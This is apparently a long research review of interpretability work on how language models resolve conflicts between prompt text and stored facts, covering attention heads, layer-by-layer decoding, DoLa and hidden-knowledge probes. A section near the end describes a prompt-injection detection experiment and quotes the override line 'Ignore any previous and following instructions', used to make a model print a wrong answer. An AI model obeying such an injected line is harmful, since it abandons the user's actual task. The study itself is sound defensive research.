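L10H7 makes GPT-2's predictions more spread out and less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues treat this only as suggestive evidence that the head serves to reduce overconfidence, and they offer two other explanations. Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so early layers may learn to copy too readily, and later heads may correct them. Alternatively, copy suppression may arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, which biases it towards repeating the current token. This last explanation would not account for the weaker copy suppression they found in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. None of the three explanations requires the head to distinguish true words from false ones.

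### What happens when the copied word is true

One way to test whether a head suppresses falsehoods or copying is to put the truth in the prompt: "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening a head that suppresses falsehoods should not make the model less accurate here, but strengthening one that suppresses copying should. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* on the heads that Ortu and colleagues had identified. When they multiplied attention to the copied word by five, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time, and when they multiplied it by ten, less than 70%. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its other answers were mostly words like "the" and "also". So the heads also suppress the true word when the model is about to copy it.

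Strengthening these heads produced so many true answers in the original experiment partly because the answer was often already in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the multiplier at ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither of the two candidates. Once the false word is suppressed, GPT-2 can often copy the right one from the product name, but without that hint it frequently has no good alternative. Pythia-6.9B showed a smaller gap. Even without hints, its true answers rose from about 30% to about 40%, which suggests that it recalled more of them from memory.

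Ortu and colleagues say they kept only facts that each model completes correctly when the prompt omits the false statement. A second re-examination, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-2's top prediction was the true word for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. In nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model may therefore have been unable to recall the fact that was meant to compete with the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiments on properly filtered sets and got much the same results, with the same heads, so the error does not undermine the main findings.

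They also tried to discourage copying by following the false statement with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", instead of repeating the sentence. With its heads unchanged, GPT-2 now gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, against 5% with the repeated sentence. Rephrasing had roughly the same effect as editing the attention values. Strengthening the two heads as well suppressed the copied word more reliably than it restored the fact. GPT-2 gave the false answer to only 175 of the 4,329 prompts, but it gave neither the true nor the false answer to another 1,403, and the true answers rose only to 64% of the total.

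In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found a single head that clearly promoted the false word, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off the first head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may divide this work among more components, or the logit lens may be missing the ones that matter. The second is a serious possibility because about half of both candidates' logits appeared only in the last layer, which the study could not explain. Either way, the simple account of two heads opposing a falsehood does not carry over to this model, which is itself small and old compared with current systems.

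L10H7 and L11H10 oppose "Google" after a false statement, "Apple" after a true one, and "love" in a proverb, so their opposition cannot be read as the model rejecting a false claim. A conflict index would rise in all three cases. When these heads push against an answer, that answer is probably a word from earlier in the text that other components were promoting.

### Pruning heads, and heads that do both jobs

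Other heads do seem to promote stored facts. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ranked the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL by how much each mattered for the stored answer, and again by how much each mattered for the answer in the prompt. They then decoded the outputs of the top 5% in each ranking. Memory heads tended to produce the stored answer, and context heads the one in the prompt. Opposition from a memory head would be better evidence that the model has the fact than opposition from L10H7.

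Their pruning method, PH3, identifies heads more carefully through path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head at a time. They run the original prompt and record every head's output, then do the same with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. Next, they rerun the original prompt with one head's output taken from the second run and every other head's output fixed at its original value, so that the other heads cannot compensate for the change and mask its effect. The head's score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers.

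To make a model rely on memory, PH3 zeroes out the heads that work against the stored answer. Averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of stored answers on questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning the heads that work against the prompt's answer raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions did not have this effect on these older models. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, the share of stored answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

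Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities, then tested them on other subjects. Pruning them raised the share of stored answers about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7% in LLaMA2-7B, but the share about countries rose only from 37.2% to 50.9% in GPT-2 XL. They call the heads "universal", which is too strong for the second result, though the set clearly transfers better than the single head that Yu and colleagues tuned. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of the damage pruning does to a model's other abilities is unknown.

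In a side experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one with the true capital and one with a false one, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. When they blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, the model appeared to be now copying the true capital from the first statement instead of extracting it from the country's name, which is harder. So when a model answers correctly despite a falsehood in the prompt, the memory heads may have contributed little.

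Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) dispute this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They found that one component can carry both kinds of information at once, which they call the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory". Their experiments also produced the role changes mentioned earlier, in which a head that favours the prompt starts to favour memory after a slight change in the conflict. Removing a "context head" can therefore remove some memory as well, and a head that helps on one prompt may do harm on another.

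Their method, JuICE, tries to allow for this by running the model twice on the same prompt. The first run records the outputs of selected heads before any edit, and the second uses those outputs to steer the model towards memory or towards the prompt. JuICE requires no retraining, and Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures. For detecting conflict rather than resolving it, the finding about shared roles is more important than the method, because if a head's role depends on the prompt, a fixed list of memory heads and context heads is not enough to show which source the model is relying on.

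### What instruction tuning changes

Most of the models discussed so far are base models, which are trained only to continue text. The models that people talk to are also trained to follow instructions, and this might have replaced the mechanisms that settle these conflicts. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They stated each false fact both in a terse form, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and in a longer, fluent passage with invented supporting details, including a career in the NBA.

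The table shows the share of prompts on which each model followed the false statement. The last column shows how much that share changed on terse prompts after the researchers disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt.

| Model | Terse statement, base → tuned | Passage, base → tuned | Change with five heads disabled, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | −31 / −10 points |
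| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | −41 / −12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | −83 / −34 points |

The tuned models were much less likely to accept a bare false statement, but they accepted nearly all of the well-written ones. Internally, little had moved. Of the ten most important heads in each base model, eight or nine were still among the top ten after tuning. Pandere and colleagues also scored each head's role as

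S = (pull towards the prompt − pull towards memory) / (|pull towards the prompt| + |pull towards memory|)

so that +1 is a pure context head and −1 a pure memory head. Only two or three heads per model changed sides. Tuning seems to have adjusted the strength of existing heads without recruiting new ones, which is what the title means by "gated".

The causal evidence is good for these models. Disabling random sets of five heads from the same part of the network changed the results by 3 points or less on average. Disabling memory heads changed them by 4 to 25 points, a smaller effect than disabling context heads. The study covers only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and most of its prompts are about which sport an athlete plays.

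It is less clear whether tuning usually makes models trust their memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model family. Averaged over six kinds of fact, further training lowered the share of stored answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital in the question-and-answer format that Yu and colleagues had used, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The same model can therefore look wholly deferential to false statements or almost immune to them, depending on the prompt format.

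### What opposition between heads can establish

When researchers know both candidate answers, they can show that particular heads push towards one or the other, and that changing those heads affects the outcome more than changing random ones. The method also works with images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested two models that accept images. One example paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the models continued with "moon". When shown the pictures for more than 430 such scenes, they gave the ordinary answer only about a quarter of the time. As in the text experiments, a small group of heads, mostly in the final layers, accounted for much of the conflict between context and memory.

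The method works only with two known candidates, which limits its use. If a model invents an author for an obscure book, the researcher does not know which other name to compare it with, and that choice determines how each head is classified. The classification also depends on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head (L24H5) that favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average Δ over the whole dataset is 0.03, so a study that looked only at averages would have missed it, although it has a strong effect on many individual prompts.

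Copy suppression also helps to explain why disabling heads can have a misleadingly small effect. McDougall and colleagues examined GPT-2 on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then hands some milk to someone. The next word should be "John", and three heads copy that name to the output. When those three are disabled, L10H7 and L11H10 have less copying to suppress, so they stop suppressing "John". This accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

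A map of one model's heads may also not fit another model trained separately. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which a fact could change partway through a document. The latest value was always also the rarest, so a model could answer correctly by learning to pick either the latest value or the rarest. All 75 trained models were at least 99.9% accurate. Liao and Liang then edited the documents so that the two rules gave different answers. In one setting, three models that differed only in their random seed answered as the rarity rule predicts on 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. These are toy models, but they show that equally accurate models can resolve a conflict differently. Pandere and colleagues found stable heads when they compared versions of one model that share a base, which is a much easier case.

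For detecting errors, the most important question is whether the opposition depends on truth. Experiments that use only false statements cannot answer it, so each one has to be repeated with the true answer in place of the false one. A head that responds to truth should oppose the prompt's answer when it is false and support it when it is true. L10H7 and L11H10 fail this test. Memory heads might pass it, since they promote the stored answer wherever it appears, but Pandere and colleagues measured the effect of disabling them only on prompts that contained a false statement. Even a head that passed would be tracking what the model had stored, so it would also signal an error when the prompt was right and the memory was out of date.

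## Reading the layers in order: correct answers that fade late

Researchers decode the model's prediction after every layer to find the depth at which one answer overtook the other, which measuring what each attention head adds to an answer doesn't show. Some have found *late suppression*, in which the score of the correct answer rises through the middle of the model and falls in the last layers. The same fall may also occur when the model answers correctly, and the decoding may be inaccurate, so late suppression alone doesn't prove that the model computed the correct answer and then overrode it.

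### Learning from wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models a series of labelled examples and then asked for the label of a new item. In the misleading prompts, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way. One toy prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then gives "beet". The model can label beet correctly, using information learned in training, or it can continue the pattern and answer "sport".

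They tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. To correct for a model's tendency to favor certain labels, they compared each label's probability with its median over the dataset. With 40 wrong examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. It was following the wrong pattern and not just making random errors, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the label that fitted that pattern about twice as often as it did without examples.

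Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens. Up to a certain depth, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or wrong. After this "critical layer", accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset. They call this "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models, including three instruction-tuned ones.

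If the late layers copy wrong labels from the examples, attention heads should be doing the copying, since only they move information between positions. The table shows average accuracy before and after Halawi and colleagues zeroed every attention head in the late layers, leaving the MLPs in place.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model → late heads off | Correct examples, full model → late heads off |
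|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% → 46.1% | 54.2% → 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% → 47.6% | 65.5% → 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 60.9% |

In GPT-J, removing the heads raised accuracy by ten points with wrong examples and lowered it by about one point with correct ones. Zeroing the late MLPs instead brought accuracy with wrong examples only to 38.0%. The explanation fits GPT-J much better than GPT-NeoX, where removing the heads did not help.

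Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual heads that do the copying. What they call a "false induction head" attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and makes those labels more likely. To find candidates, they scored each head's attention as

PM = A_same − A_other / (n − 1)

where A_same is its attention to labels of examples from the item's own class, A_other its attention to the remaining labels, and n the number of possible labels. They took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only the toy prompts. Zeroing these five closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples, averaged over the 14 real datasets, while zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy prompts, the five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one. When only half the examples were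 wrong, removing them closed about 15% of the gap on average, and on some datasets it widened the gap.

A prompt that calls every vegetable a "sport" could be setting up a code, so a model that follows it isn't clearly making a mistake. Halawi and colleagues therefore replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in one sentiment dataset with "A" and "B", which have no meaning of their own. The early layers' predictions had beaten chance with the original labels, but with the new ones they did not. This suggests that the early accuracy came from what the model knew about the words "positive" and "negative", and that the later layers did override some knowledge.

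The finding also holds with the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They repeated the experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where the plain lens is unreliable. On one dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with wrong examples in the prompt peaked at 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

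But overthinking also occurs with correct examples, where stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets across all the models. So a right answer that leads halfway through the layers but not at the end does not prove that the prompt contained something false.

### One bad example among several good ones

In Halawi and colleagues' prompts, the examples contradicted what the model had learned in training. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) avoided this conflict in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* by using rules that a model can learn only from the prompt. In one task, the model has to work out an unnamed arithmetic operation from examples of its results. In the other, invented words stand for real ones, so that "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". The researchers then corrupted one example so that it followed a different rule.

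One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy still fell when seven good examples surrounded the bad one. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

Probes could read both rules from the early and middle layers. With the logit lens, neither was visible until the late layers, where both appeared together. In the deepest layer that Jiao and colleagues show, the correct rule had an average probability of 39% and the corrupted one 22%. Without corruption, the figures were 53% and 0%. This is internal conflict in which, on average, the corrupted rule grew more probable alongside the correct one but never overtook it.

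The layers in between also show a sharp dip. On uncorrupted prompts, the probability of the correct rule reached 62%, fell to 23% a little deeper in the model, and then recovered to 53%. On corrupted prompts, the probabilities of both rules dipped at the same depth. The uncorrupted prompts had no false rule to suppress the correct one, and the model ended up favouring the correct rule, so a drop like this isn't enough on its own to show that a model is suppressing the truth.

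Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to one example and change their output sharply when it is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule when a bad example is present. Masking a few heads of either kind improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11% (relative), whereas masking random heads reduced it. The largest gains were in models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B no version of the intervention improved accuracy by more than 2%, and in Llama-3.1-8B none improved it by more than 5%.

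### Counting letters

A question like "How many p's are in apple?" contains nothing false, so wrong examples in the prompt can't explain a model's failure to answer it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did only about as well as random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models output "1" for almost every question, while the Llama models' answers were spread almost evenly.

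The models still had information about the letters. Datta and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the word's last token, and in most layers the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time on words they had not seen in training. They succeeded whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B did noticeably worse at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information had not reached that position.

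To find out what happened to the rest, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track

Δp = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

through the layers, and they treat a rise in Δp as suppression of the correct answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost the whole rise came from the MLP in the final layer, which added about 7.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B it was more spread out, with about 4 points from the second-to-last MLP, 9 from the final attention heads and 8 from the final MLP. Larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, and so did instruction-tuned ones.

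They describe these late components as "negative circuits" that weaken the correct signal, but the measurements don't establish that. The measurements average about 100 prompts for each model, all of which the model answered wrongly. Δp must end above zero on these prompts because the model chose the wrong count. If neither count has much probability in the early layers, Δp starts near zero and has to rise somewhere. It can also rise while the correct count gains probability. If the correct count goes from 10% to 20% and the wrong one from 12% to 40%, Δp grows from 2 to 20 points.

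A comparison with correct answers is missing. When a word contains one "p", Qwen's tendency to answer "1" makes it right. If the final layers push towards "1" there too, they are promoting a default answer, and describing them as suppressing the truth makes little sense. Datta and colleagues did find one late head in Qwen2.5-3B that made the right answer less likely when they patched in its output from a clean run. This is causal evidence that one component does harm, but it doesn't show how the head behaves when the model's default is right.

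### Forbidden words

An instruction can also prohibit the correct answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer and prohibited it. For example, Rana asked for the capital of France and told the model not to use the word "Paris". The model used the prohibited word in 5% of its answers when the word's probability without the prohibition was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

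Rana then compared successes and failures among the very likely words. Without the prohibition, the word's final probability was nearly the same in both groups, at 93% and 94%. With it, the probability fell to 22% in successes but only to 86% in failures. The logit lens showed almost nothing until the last six of the model's 28 layers (22 to 27, counting from zero), where the groups separated. In successes, the forbidden word peaked around layer 25 and then fell, while in failures it kept rising. In the last layer, the MLP added 9.7 points to the word's logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively.

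These late layers also have a causal role. When Rana replaced the vector after the last layer with its counterpart from a run without the prohibition, the forbidden word became 38 percentage points more likely in successes. In failures, the same kind of replacement at layer 24 made the word about 15 points less likely, which suggests that naming the word in the prohibition had helped make it more likely. Rana acknowledges that part of the contrast between successes and failures is circular, because a failure is by definition a prompt on which the word remained likely.

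When the model succeeds on a factual question, the true answer fades late because the model is doing what the user asked. A detector for true answers that fade in the last layers would therefore flag the successes and miss the failures.

Rana's experiment also shows that a plausible sign of failure can easily mislead. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the study did not include the figure for successes, and without it the attention pattern looks like an explanation of the failures. A more useful sign was that the prohibition had raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

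### Final layers that restrain correct answers

A correct answer's probability can fall in the last layers even when the model is simply recalling a fact. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and decoded its predictions layer by layer. "France" appeared first, and "Paris" overtook it at layer 10, when an MLP shifted the residual stream from the country towards its capital. The probabilities of both words then dropped steeply in the last two layers.

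Lv and colleagues traced the drop to two processes in the final layer. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first position in the prompt and raise the probability of common tokens such as "and" and "a", which lowers the probability of "Paris". The final MLP pushes the residual stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by frequency. When they blocked the first process and subtracted the second, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

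They observed this restraint in models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Their explanation, which also applies to copy suppression, is that training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Some of the drop also has a more mundane cause. "The capital of France is" could continue with "not" or "a", so a lower probability for "Paris" may be sensible. The late drop was smaller when the prompt included examples showing that a city name should follow. Lv and colleagues note that earlier work missed the drop because it tracked only the answer's rank, which can stay at first place while the probability falls.

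GPT-2 small loses 20 points on these questions, more than the 7.5 points that Datta and colleagues attribute to Llama's final MLP. The models and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it means the size of a late fall can't by itself distinguish errors from correct answers.

The top guess also changes routinely from layer to layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track four open models as they continued Wikipedia passages. In the first layer, the top guess was usually one of the ten most common tokens, and about 80% of these guesses had changed by the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the available options rose among Pythia-6.9B's top guesses in the first half of its layers, and the model then kept switching between them. On film reviews, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

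That default could look like late suppression. If a model wrongly labels a favourable review "negative", the right answer would have led through the middle layers and lost at the end, even if those layers never assessed the review. Halawi and colleagues guard against this by comparing each label's score with that label's median, so a label doesn't score higher just because it is always ahead.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between right and wrong answers. The researchers selected correct and incorrect answers that Mistral-7B had given with at least 95% confidence, keeping only errors that it repeated when resampled. Under the logit lens, both kinds of answer stayed unsettled through the first 85% of the layers, then settled rapidly. Their paths were so similar that the researchers found no early warning of an error. When the model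 answered wrongly, the correct name usually ended far down the ranking. Many of the questions were about obscure subjects, so the model may often have had no right answer to suppress.

How late a model settles on an answer may still be a weak sign of error. *Prediction depth* is the layer after which the top answer stops changing. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports a positive correlation between prediction depth and wrong answers in 97% of cases across several models and datasets, so wrong answers tend to settle later. But the correlation was below 0.3 in 80% of cases, which means that prediction depth explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether answers were wrong.

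### Telling an override from a decoding artefact

The lens may also make a correct answer appear to fade. Belrose and colleagues compared the average prediction of the plain logit lens with the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B and found a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested differed by less than 0.01 bits. If a lens overrates certain tokens in the middle layers, those tokens will appear to fall in later layers on almost any prompt.

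Simple programming errors can have a similar effect. In the first version of Rana's study, the code applied the model's final normalisation twice at the last layer, where the interesting changes occur. The corrected code confirms for every prompt that the lens reproduces the model's real output at the last layer. Any study of late suppression can run this check with almost no extra effort.

Decoding a single component's output is riskier than decoding the residual stream. When Lv and colleagues applied the lens to the output of the MLP that moves GPT-2 from "France" to "Paris", the lens gave both words a probability of zero, because the output was almost at right angles to both. The MLP's effect became visible only after they added its output to the residual stream, where a small shift was enough to change the top-ranked word.

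If a right answer appears to fade under the plain lens, the tuned lens is a useful check. If the tuned lens also shows the right answer in the middle layers, as in Belrose and colleagues' replication of overthinking, a decoding artefact is less likely. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the tuned lens tends to hide answers that the model later drops.

Barez and colleagues stress that the lens readings are correlational, so neither lens can show that a component caused the fall. Showing causation requires ablating the component, with random components ablated as a control, as Halawi and colleagues did with GPT-J's heads.

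A successful ablation doesn't show whether the suppression is related to error. Removing the suppression that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 restores the right answer, but that suppression operates on ordinary questions about capitals. Only a comparison with correct answers can show whether suppression is related to error. The correct answers should come from the same kind of question and end with similar confidence, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because otherwise any difference may reflect how sure the model was. The same checks apply to late shifts that appear when a user insists on a mistaken view.

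### Amplifying what the late layers add

A system could use disagreement between layers to choose a better answer. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", proposes comparing the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer and favouring tokens that have gained probability. In the paper's example, a model has to name the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is likely at every depth because it is a plausible city, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the late layers.

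For each new token, the method applies the output matrix to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer N. It then scores each candidate x as

score(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

where q is the probability at that layer. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible, which stops the method from choosing nonsense that rose from almost nothing. With invented numbers, if "Seattle" stays at 50% its score is log 1, or 0. If "Olympia" rises from 5% to 30%, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and it wins despite being less likely in the final layer.

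DoLa relies on nearly the opposite of what Halawi and colleagues found. If the probability of a right answer falls from 40% to 30% in the late layers while that of a false one rises from 10% to 25%, ordinary decoding still gives the right answer, but DoLa switches to the false one. It amplifies whatever the late layers add, which can be stored facts or copied mistakes.

On the original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, DoLa worked well on some tests. It raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For instance, the 33-billion-parameter model said with ordinary decoding that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, but gave the correct advice with DoLa. Scores for choosing the factual ending to a paragraph rose by about 4 points at most. Scores on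 school mathematics problems rose by up to about 3 points, though the smallest model did slightly worse. DoLa adds at most 8% to the time needed to generate each token.

The method also depends on comparing the right layers. Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose a range of layers for each task, settling on late layers for TruthfulQA and early layers for the paragraph and mathematics tests. Picking a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. The method did not improve factual accuracy in a small GPT-2, and it cannot correct a falsehood that the model learned in training.

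Later results are less encouraging. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often selects the earliest layer available, whose prediction carries so little information that subtracting it barely changes the answer. *PruneCD* instead gets the weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the comparison layer from attention patterns. This method matches or beats DoLa on TruthfulQA and on choosing factual endings, but the paper leaves freely written answers for future work. Huang and colleagues tested five methods, including DoLa, for correcting confident errors without retraining. None removed more than about 8% of the errors while leaving at least 97% of correct answers intact. DoLa has become a standard baseline, but its large early gains on TruthfulQA have not led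 to a general remedy for false answers.

### Flagging an unusual path

The sequence of predictions through the layers can also be used to detect *prompt injection*, in which an attacker inserts text to try to replace the user's instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia-12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added line that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions" and told the model to print a particular wrong answer.

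For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to record the log probability of every answer option after every layer. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to the paths from normal prompts only, so the training data contained no attacks. As a baseline, they measured how far the model's hidden state at a single middle layer was from its usual range. The table shows results for four of the datasets, using the better of the two detectors.

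| Dataset | Accuracy, normal → injected | AUC, path through the layers | AUC, one middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The path gave perfect or nearly perfect detection on five of the nine datasets, and the attack had greatly reduced accuracy on all five. The single-layer baseline did equally well on them. The path was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge, and on MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, the baseline scored 1.00 and the path at best 0.74. Overall, following the prediction through every layer added little to a simple measure of how unusual the hidden state was.

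Later anomaly detectors that track mechanisms have had the same problem. The injection test was also fairly easy. Every attack used the same sentence except for the wrong answer it named, and no normal prompt contained anything like it, so a detector could succeed by noticing the extra instruction. Belrose and colleagues did not include harmless prompts with equally unusual instructions, so we can't tell whether the path indicates an attack or only an unfamiliar request.

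## Comparing hidden states with answers: does the model know more than it says?

Unlike the logit lens, a probe can find information that isn't part of the model's developing next-word prediction. Researchers have therefore used probes to test whether a model's hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than its replies do. If they do, the model has *hidden knowledge*, meaning information about the right answer that researchers can read from its internals but that doesn't show in its answers. Some of its errors might then occur because another internal mechanism overrode the correct information. But the same gap could come from a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no", or from a probe that has learned to do the task itself.

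### Choosing among a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made an early case for hidden knowledge in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four Mistral and Llama 3 models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each answer was correct. Many earlier probes read the hidden state at the last token. Orgad and colleagues read it at the part of the text that answers the question, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised the AUC for the instruction-tuned Mistral from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the best probability-based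 score.

The probes rarely beat the output probabilities on datasets they were not trained on, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several task-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely improved accuracy where the model was usually right anyway. It raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some other groups of questions, including questions where the hidden states favoured the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one and only occasionally the right one.

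However, a probe that rejects wrong answers may only be detecting uncertainty. A model's internals could indicate that "Bridgeport" is a guess even if nothing in them connects Connecticut with Hartford.

### Scoring every candidate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to rule this out by comparing many candidate answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some way of scoring answers:

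K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

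The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to judge which were right. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The external scores included the probability that the model would write the answer and P(True), the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

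The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored the candidates for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
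| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs. K measures only this ranking, so it doesn't matter that the probe gives even the right answers less than a 50% chance of being right.

Averaged over the models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

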